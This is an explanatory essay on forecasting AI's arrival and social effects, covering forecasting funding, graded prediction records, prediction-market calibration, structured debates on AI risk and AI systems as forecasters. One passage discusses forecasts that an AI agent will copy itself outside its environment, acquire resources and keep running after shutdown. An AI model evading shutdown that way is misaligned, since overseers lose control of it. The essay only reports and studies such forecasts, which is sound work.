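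*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* recommends doing useful policy work now while keeping the contacts and flexibility to act in a crisis, so that plans don't rely on one predicted date. Some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had spent years writing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly.

### Spending on society as well as on AI

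More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call assessing and forecasting AI's effects on society one of the most central goals of risk assessment. They want researchers to combine trends, data on how people use AI, and models of future harm, and to revise their forecasts as field tests produce results. The forecasts would also help researchers decide which tests to run.

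Song and colleagues take up what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early on a risk may prove useless, but waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. They recommend methods that other industries use for accidents that haven't happened yet. In nuclear safety, for example, engineers estimate the probability of each failure that could lead to an accident and combine them. Such methods are not yet widely used for AI. Their document shows that a broad group of scientists considers this work important, but a list of agreed topics isn't enough to decide how to divide a budget among them, and there is no sign yet that any funder has used it for that purpose.

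The same document lists research on society's resilience as a priority. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for it. Most work on advanced AI's risks tries to change which systems companies build and who can use them. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this approach will get harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. People can also steal models or remove their safeguards.

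Adaptation means reducing the harm an AI system does once people have it. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into three kinds, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal a company's secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can train employees to recognise such emails and give few of them access to sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so a successful theft does less damage (remedy).

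A hypothetical example shows why adaptation is worth paying for even when AI companies have good safeguards. Suppose criminals use AI for 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success causes $1 million in losses, for a total of $100 million. Filters on AI models that stop half the attempts would save $50 million, and training employees to halve the success rate would save another $25 million. If the criminals switch to a downloaded model without filters, the filters save nothing and the training saves $50 million, so adaptation is worth most when the other safeguards fail.

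For comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of spending on climate change goes to adaptation, though this doesn't show that AI funders should spend the same share. Much adaptation also takes years, so an early forecast date weakens the case for it, as it did for the six-year project. But some adaptation, such as training employees to recognise deceptive emails, is useful whatever the date.

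### Does forecasting take money from the work itself?

In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that donors linked to effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, mostly on websites, tools and tournaments, without demonstrably improving decisions. The writer compared this with charities that can count the lives they have saved, and thought people kept forecasting partly because it is a game that makes them feel useful.

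The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that its research had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior American security officials, but said most of the details were confidential. The Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, said under the same post that it had informed leading AI laboratories and was advising a British minister's team, but it gave no details either. Outsiders can't check whether this work changed or improved any decision, though the claims may be true and the Institute says it shares its evidence with its funders. One sceptical reader thought the companies would probably have behaved the same anyway.

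A stronger defence of forecasting is that one good forecast can inform many decisions. A participant in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* argued that better risk estimates could be very valuable to a large foundation because they might lead it to redirect almost all of its money. In the example of the two projects, a study that was right 80% of the time was worth $250,000 to a foundation with a single $5 million grant to make. A funder making 200 such choices, worth $1 billion in total, could gain up to $50 million from the same study. But a study that was right 70% of the time would be worth nothing at any budget.

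Forecasting can also draw attention to whatever is easy to measure. For example, anyone could check the answers to Open Philanthropy's questions about supercomputers and paper counts, but those answers revealed little about AI's dangers. Johnston (2022), in *Which possible AI impacts should receive the most additional attention*, asked for harms concrete enough for a prediction tournament. The few replies included dictatorships entrenched by AI and suffering on an enormous scale, but neither came with a date or a rule for deciding whether it had happened. A funder who supported only work on forecastable harms would neglect these. The remedy is to forecast smaller events that would make such harms more likely, such as a government using AI to read all its citizens' messages, and to assess the rest without scored forecasts.

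### Spreading the work across several dates

Following a shared forecast is risky because everyone can be wrong at once. Suppose ten foundations each have a 30% chance of planning for the wrong date. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten follow the same forecast, that chance is 30%. The organisations described here are far from independent. Coefficient Giving sends job seekers to 80,000 Hours, commissions research from the Forecasting Research Institute and funds Epoch AI. One commenter on Ord's essay tries to limit the problem by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to other people, so that nobody counts the same opinion twice.

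Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. He calculated that a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since moved his dates earlier, gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord also thinks the leading AI companies and the politics may be different in 2035, so work that depends on today's circumstances may lose its value even if it finishes in time.

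Uncertainty about the date doesn't by itself justify splitting money between short and long projects, however. Suppose the foundation in the earlier example now has $10 million, still thinks the two forecasts equally likely, and can fund a second project of each length. If the second six-year project is as good as the first, the foundation should fund both, because together they are worth $21 million, compared with $19.25 million for one project of each length. If the second is only half as good because the best people are already busy, two six-year projects are worth $15.75 million, and one of each is better. Funding one of each also makes total failure less likely. Two six-year projects both finish too late 47.5% of the time, while one of each fails completely only if AI arrives within two years, which has a 12.5% chance.

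Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while AI safety specialists may do too little work that takes five years or more. The commenter who gives a 50% chance of automated AI research within five years disagrees about the specialists, arguing that people have more influence if AI comes soon, and that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. That seems right for a method of testing AI systems, which researchers can keep using, but not for founding a new academic field, which can't be done in two years.

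Ord says he is unsure how much existing work assumes AI will arrive early, because it is hard to see all of it. A large funder could help by recording, for every grant, when the work should start to be useful and how likely the grantmaker thought it was that AI would arrive before then.

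## Public scorecards and structured disagreement

Most people come across forecasts about AI in an argument, where one side quotes a date or a percentage and the other dismisses it. Some writers try to improve these arguments by grading past predictions in public. Open platforms combine probability estimates from anyone who wants to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute has also brought people who disagree about AI risk together for weeks to find out what would change their minds.

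### Grading predictions in public

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of AI research, business and policy, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% counting each partial hit as half.

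Up to the 2024 edition, with half credit, forecasts about industry scored 75% and those about research 63%, while those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. Similarly, the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 post held up better than the political ones. But geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, so changing one verdict from a miss to a hit would add 25 points to that category's score. The six forecasts about policy don't fit the pattern, since they scored 67%.

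The State of AI Report gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can check the grading. These examples come from its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all the forecasts.

| Forecast (year made) | Reason given for the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition models match the best one with a tenth of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training (2021) | A model with about a fifth of the parameters scored 89.5%, against 90.9% | Hit |
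| An AI-generated song enters the Billboard top 10 or Spotify's top hits of 2024 (2023) | An earlier song "already did this"; another reached number 27 in Germany | Hit |
| Authorities investigate an AI media company over misuse in the 2024 US election (2023) | "Not yet, but there's still time" | Partial |
| No self-driving car company drives over 15 million miles in 2019 (2019) | Waymo drove the most, 1.45 million | Hit |
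| Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms becomes an explicit part of the US–China trade war (2018) | Did not happen within the year | Miss |

The first two grades look generous, but changing the first to a partial hit and the second to a miss would lower the overall score across 69 forecasts only from 57% to 55%. The credit given for partial hits can affect a single year's score far more. Of the ten forecasts made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The score for that year is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits get no credit, half credit or full credit.

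A forecast's wording can matter as much as its grading. The forecast about self-driving cars was based on a belief that progress would be slow, and it would have been right even if Waymo had driven ten times as far. If the limit had been 1 million miles, the same belief would have produced a miss. The chip forecast was early rather than wrong, since chips were central to American export controls by 2022. The writers still count it as a miss, a stricter standard than Benjamin Todd applied to company leaders' late predictions.

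The writers say that every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline. It should be easy to settle one of their nine forecasts for 2027, that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Another is only "AGI 2027", with no threshold. The writers also say they never edit the original wording, but according to a note beside one forecast, the 2024 edition broadened it to cover an AI company either acquiring or building a chip firm.

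### Who chooses the predictions

A different choice of predictions gives a very different score. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Taylor graded a dozen predictions about 2025. One was correct, one partly correct, and the other ten false or mostly false. Most of them overestimated AI.

Taylor calls this a convenience sample and points out that people who make bold claims about the near future tend to expect AI to impress. The only clear success was Gary Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. A sample of benchmark forecasts could have shown that enthusiasts were about right, as they were in the AI Digest survey for the same year. The gap between Taylor's one in twelve and the State of AI Report's 48% therefore doesn't show which group forecasts better.

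Taylor also had to interpret the predictions. In 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. Taylor judged this "false in the relevant sense", reasoning that the number of lines isn't a relevant measure. That may be a sensible view of programming, but the prediction didn't specify a measure, so another grader could have reached the opposite verdict.

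Grading more predictions doesn't solve these problems. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) covers 5,807 graded claims from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and finds that 41% came true. One success it features is a prediction on 12 November 2026 that Anthropic would probably go public that month, which the company did a week later. This counts as much towards the hit rate as a correct forecast made ten years ahead.

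### What a hit rate leaves out

Suppose three people each predict the same ten events, and five happen. A scorecard that records only hits and misses gives all three the same score.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Hit rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% for the five that happened, 10% for the five that didn't | 50% | 0.01 |
| Second | 50% for all ten | 50% | 0.25 |
| Third | 90% for all ten | 50% | 0.41 |

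The first forecaster knew a great deal, the second claimed to know nothing, and the third was badly overconfident.

The State of AI Report defends its record by arguing that most of its forecasts concerned unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong comparison. That is a good point, but judging the record this way requires knowing how likely the events were. Of the 69 forecasts, 33 came true, which is excellent if their average chance was 30% (about 21 expected) but poor if it was 60% (about 41 expected). Future reports could settle the matter by printing a percentage beside each prediction.

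Only one of the dozen predictions in Taylor's review came with a probability. It gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so its Brier score is 0.36. A later OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. A list of hits and misses doesn't distinguish this prediction, which was less than nine months too early, from another in the review, that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

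Public grading is still worth doing, because forecasters who expect to be graded have a reason to make forecasts that can be checked. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined the track record of old forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge.

### The record of open platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid several of these problems by setting the resolution rules in advance and recording everyone's probabilities. In an early analysis, Metaculus examined 64 of its AI questions that had resolved "yes" or "no". The median of its users' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

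Critics had called the forecasts close to chance, citing a score of 0.237. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. It also calculated that, even if its users' probabilities had been exactly right, bad luck would have produced a score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

But 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved "yes", answering 30% every time would have done about as well as Metaculus' users. The evidence from 88 questions about quantities is stronger. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, as if it had asked whether the answer would be above 10, above 11 and so on. Its users scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. Metaculus was assessing its own product, and it cautioned that a good overall record doesn't guarantee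 accuracy on any particular question, such as the date of AGI.

A far larger study, first released as *The knowability of the future*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Overall, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the probabilities were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

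The study also found biases in subjects that are very important to governments. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections.

Good overall calibration can hide opposite errors on different topics. Suppose traders give a 40% chance to each of 100 events in a conflict and 100 events in an election. If 30 of the conflict events and 50 of the election events happen, the overall rate is 80 out of 200, or exactly 40%, even though the traders' forecasts were ten percentage points too high on the conflict and ten too low on the election.

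The technology result and the finding that expert panels underestimated AI progress can both be true, though they seem to conflict. "Technology" presumably covers much more than AI, and many contracts are about whether something will happen by a close deadline. People may expect too many product launches this year and still underestimate benchmark scores five years from now, so it would be a mistake to subtract a few points from every AI forecast because of the study.

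The economist Alex Tabarrok welcomed the findings on prediction markets' calibration with "Can't beat that" (*Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, 2026). Decker objected that well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, and compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts (*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, 2026). The markets generally did better, including against a university's forecasts of deaths in armed conflict, but they didn't consistently beat sports betting. Decker also found that extra money in a market didn't make it more accurate in the short run.

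Decker's test is more useful for public debate, because a market helps readers only if it improves on what they could have learned elsewhere. The test also needs to score the market and the alternative source on the same questions. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* (2026) gives the market's Brier score a day before resolution as 0.025, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters on geopolitics. But the superforecasters' questions were much harder, so the comparison doesn't show that traders are more skilful.

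There is more reason to doubt prediction markets on scientific questions. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026), which reports that researchers question how well markets forecast outbreaks. A debate that relied on the price could therefore depend heavily on the day somebody looked it up, though the fall doesn't prove that 19% was unreasonable at the time. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* is more favorable and argues that traders' interests and readers' needs fit best in tracking risks like these.

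### Bringing opponents together

A market price doesn't show why people disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The participants were 11 specialists worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

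Participants spent a median of 49 hours on the project. They discussed each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their view of the long-run risk. For each candidate question, they estimated the risk of catastrophe if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no".

Neither group moved far towards the other. The worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people, and the result doesn't show that discussion is useless for everyone else.

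Even a good crux may do little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried group puts the risk at 20% and a sceptical group puts it at 0.4%, a gap of 19.6 points. The crux is whether testers will find a particular dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030.

| | Worried group | Sceptical group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" | 50% | 20% | |
| Risk if "yes" | 30% | 1% | 29 points |
| Risk if "no" | 10% | 0.25% | 9.75 points |

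A "yes" would make both groups more worried but push them further apart. If the real chance of a "yes" is 35%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 0.35 × 29 + 0.65 × 9.75 = 16.5 points, about 3 less than now. If they had agreed on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap wouldn't have shrunk, because neither group expects its own view to change on average. On average, a near-term question can narrow this kind of gap only if people disagree about its answer.

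In the real project, one of the best questions was expected to close the gap by about 5%, or roughly 1 point out of 20. The question was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress produced no such ability. Otherwise, the groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group's best questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI.

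A version of that question is now on a public scorecard. The State of AI Report predicts that by 2027 a deployed AI agent will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after somebody shuts down the original. If that happens, the Institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare those estimates with what they said they would believe, a check that few public arguments about AI allow.

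The two groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would be able to outperform people cheaply at most tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do severe harm, such as causing a large fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly AI would become dangerous and how well society would respond. The economists in Karger's later survey likewise disagreed more about AI's effects than about its abilities.

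This result was useful even though few people changed their minds. A convincing test of a dangerous ability would be more likely to persuade a sceptic of this kind than repeating the theory. But the project gives a government that has to act before 2030 little reason to expect that waiting will produce agreement.

### Do forecasts change what the public thinks?

The public may respond quite differently from people who spend 49 hours on a question. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang describe an experiment with roughly 2,400 American adults. Different groups read that experts expected AI to transform work by dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. An early date made people slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation, but it had little effect on when they expected those losses or on their support for policies such as retraining and a basic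 income.

If that result holds more widely, moving a forecast from 2060 to 2030 changes public opinion much less than writers on AI timelines might hope or fear. But the study's participants read one short text, whereas people who follow the news have now heard warnings like Amodei's for more than a year. The participants also answered when AI was less capable, and a date that seemed far-fetched then may be easier to believe now.

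Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off in people's attention, but legislators have limited time and could still neglect one problem for another.

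These experiments don't show whether people trust a forecaster less for stating uncertainty. A study from outside AI suggests that any loss of trust is small. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a vague verbal warning reduced it more. The figures described the present, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts. Still, it suggests that the writer of a scenario like *AI 2027* could give the range of likely dates in the opening lines without losing much trust.

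## Forecasts made by AI systems

AI systems can now produce a careful probability for a public question in minutes. Until recently, getting one meant finding a prediction market that covered the question or hiring a team of forecasters. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, tried this for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) by asking whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same evidence, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

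### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary LLM, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that leads it through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that breaks a forecasting question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, and discards anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then each make a forecast, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

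Metaculus runs simpler bots and has published their instructions, which tell the model to write down how much time is left until the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be "no", one way it could be "yes", and finally a probability. Each bot does this five times and combines the answers.

Some systems also correct for over- or underconfidence. Suppose the median of a system's answers is 90%, but events it rated 90% likely have happened only 80% of the time. The system is overconfident, so its forecasts should move towards 50%. A common correction raises the odds to a fixed power. Here, raising odds of 9 to 1 (90%) to the power 0.63 gives about 4 to 1 (80%). The same power turns 97% into about 90% and leaves 50% unchanged. An underconfident system needs a power above 1. Choosing the power requires a record of similar questions that have already resolved,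 which exists for next month's interest rates but not for AI's effects in 2040.

The main advantage of these systems is speed. Robert de Neufville, a writer on forecasting who works with Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an LLM can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

### How AI drew level

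Metaculus has run the most direct contests between bots and human forecasters. A team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. When the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability). A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. For example, if the Pros said 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score −20. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores.

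| Contest | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is about as large as the difference between forecasting 60% and 59.8%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But only the best bots have caught up with the Pros. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten Pros each outscored every bot.

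The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026 the Institute announced that the accuracy of several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. It said the results were more consistent with a tie than with the AI systems being ahead.

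Harford reports October scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50, and one with perfect foresight would score 100. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of about 0.097.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that anyone can enter. Preseen's system came third in spring 2026, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the unfinished summer Cup, including first. De Neufville, who had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, compares these results to exhibition matches but now thinks AI is close to their level.

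AI caught up sooner than many forecasters had expected. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recorded that Nate Silver guessed AI would match top forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen guessed it would take one or two. Early in 2026, the median superforecaster on the Institute's panel expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while the median expert expected it to do so by 2030.

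Narayanan and Kapoor, however, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. The results so far are consistent with their prediction.

### Which objections still stand

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the July announcement in a piece titled *Not So Fast*. The table compares the objections in that piece and in the company's earlier *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* with the later evidence.

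| Objection | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters are far more accurate on questions from prediction markets | Overtaken in July, when Cassi AI's system ranked above them |
| Metaculus' Pros win every contest "by a large margin" | Overtaken by the spring and summer results |
| The superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better | Partly answered: in spring the Pros could discuss each question for three days and were barely ahead |
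| The human forecasts date from July 2024 | Still stands; the Institute planned a new round for autumn 2026 |
| Databases can answer many of the questions, so they test judgment poorly | Still stands |
| AI may simply repeat market prices | Partly tested |

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested the last objection. ForecastBench gives human and AI forecasters a recent market price for each market question. Of 527 entries, 442 scored clearly worse than they would have by just submitting that price. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters seemed to do slightly better, but with so many entries, two could do this well by luck. The benchmark's own simple models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and only 51.5 when they didn't. A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster would often reach a similar figure.

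These results matter for forecasting AI's social effects because questions such as how many clerks a new model will displace rarely have an active prediction market. Specialised systems can search the news instead, but it is much less certain how well they forecast without a market price to start from.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which AI did no better than the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The superforecasters' Brier score on that one question was better than the market's by less than 0.01.

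### Why tests on past events mislead

Developers can get results much faster by asking an AI system about events that have already happened. But the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search may return an article written afterwards. If a system's true Brier score is 0.20 and it finds the answers to one in ten questions this way, its measured score falls to 0.18. It could then appear more accurate than people who scored 0.19 without seeing any answers. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

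Long-range forecasts by AI systems are hard to test. To find out whether a system can forecast ten years ahead, researchers must either wait until 2036 or ask it in 2026 about the decade since 2016, which it has already read about. By 2036 the system will be obsolete, so its record will be weak evidence of how well the systems in use then can forecast.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

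Metaculus' spring questions all resolved within about five months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Lawmakers, however, need to know what a policy would change, often over decades. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of question on which AI forecasters' accuracy is still unproven.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts around late 2025. They did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the conditional ones. Forecasting specialists told Alexander that AI had probably improved since then but was still worse than top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a better test.

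Forecasting the effects of a policy is harder than forecasting whether an event will happen. One proposal is to have AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and then compare futures that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which would be too many for a human team but might cost little to forecast with AI. For example, a forecaster could compare countries that do and don't restrict AI in hiring while holding their economic growth and the strength of their regulators constant. This would remove the bias from those two factors but not from any that the forecaster left out. Holding constant something that the policy itself changes, such as how many firms use AI, would also hide part of the policy's effect.

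At least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The Institute is testing causal forecasts by replaying the strategy game *Freeciv* with one thing changed, though a game is much simpler than a labour market.

Like the human panels, AI forecasters have underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's system did so in September, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. One possible reason for the shared mistake is a preference for the status quo, which Metaculus instructs its bots to favour because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for most questions, but not for those about a field that is speeding up.

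There is hardly any evidence on how well AI systems forecast long-range questions. Alexander asked two systems for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He still supported the campaign for such a treaty, reasoning that the question was unlike those the systems had proved good at. He may be right, but people can use that argument to dismiss any long-range forecast they dislike.

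### Forecasting the results of experiments

The best evidence that AI can forecast the effects of a policy comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). A treatment effect is the difference that a policy, product or other intervention makes to the people who receive it. Economists often register the plan for an experiment before they run it. Vivalt gave these plans to AI models that had no internet access and asked them to predict the results of studies that came out after the models' training data ended.

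The first version, in October, covered 889 effects from 39 papers, and 673 of those effects passed the screening. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers released since May. Half of its forecasts were within 0.054 standard deviations of the result, compared with 0.092 for a rule that predicts the average effect found in the other papers. If monthly earnings have a standard deviation of $1,000, those errors are $54 and $92.

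Vivalt enlarged the sample in November. The table gives the mean squared error, which, like a Brier score, is better when lower.

| Version of the study | GPT-6 Astra | Always predict no effect | Predict the other papers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| October: 339 effects, papers count equally | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
| November: 862 effects, papers count equally | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| November: 862 effects, effects count equally | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

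In October, the model's error was 53% lower than the better simple rule's. In the larger sample, the advantage was smaller but still substantial, at 40%, or 36% if every effect counts equally. The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 75% to 83%.

The sample may make AI look better at forecasting than it is. The models had turned the plans into 9,922 questions, and in October Vivalt could match fewer than one in ten with a usable result. Well-documented experiments may also be the easiest to forecast. Beating simple rules doesn't show that AI would beat an economist who knows the subject.

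Most of the studies were randomised, so Vivalt was testing forecasts of causal effects, which election and market questions don't test. But a retraining trial with 500 workers can't show what happens when a million retrained workers compete for the same jobs, and researchers can't randomly assign advanced AI to countries. Vivalt's study therefore gives more support for using AI to compare possible responses to job losses than for using it to predict the losses. A labour ministry with 40 proposed retraining schemes and money to test four could use AI forecasts to help choose which four to test. Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the forecasts are most uncertain and the answer could change a decision.

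### Cheap forecasts and shared mistakes

A parliamentary library could get AI forecasts on 500 bills for $4,000, at $8 a question, and update them every week for about $208,000 a year. Human superforecasters take weeks and cost thousands of dollars per question. De Neufville thinks the larger benefit is that decision makers could ask what would make an outcome more or less likely.

Harford cites research by Tetlock and colleagues in which taking part in forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised. The library's staff may not get that benefit from reading a machine's answer, though.

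One worry is that many people will rely on the same few models, and there is good evidence that forecasters already do. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring contest, the ten best-placed respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Asking the same model again does not provide a second opinion either. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, each model's two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.99.

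If ten systems are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is typically wrong by about 3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by about 9. Nobody has measured how often AI systems share errors on social questions.

People also worry that companies' models will give biased forecasts about their own products. This already matters, because Senator Sanders's staff used ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs AI would replace. Alexander thinks a company might be biased, or a government might force bias on its country's models, but there is no evidence yet that either has distorted a forecast.

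Researchers could begin to check whether AI models favour their makers by comparing how each company's models answered forecasting questions about that company and about its rivals. Metaculus already has data for this from the spring contest, in which it ran 65 bots with the same instructions but different models or search tools. The questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public and whether the US government would treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A bias on questions like these would also lower a model's score within months, whereas a bias about jobs in 2040 could go unnoticed until then.
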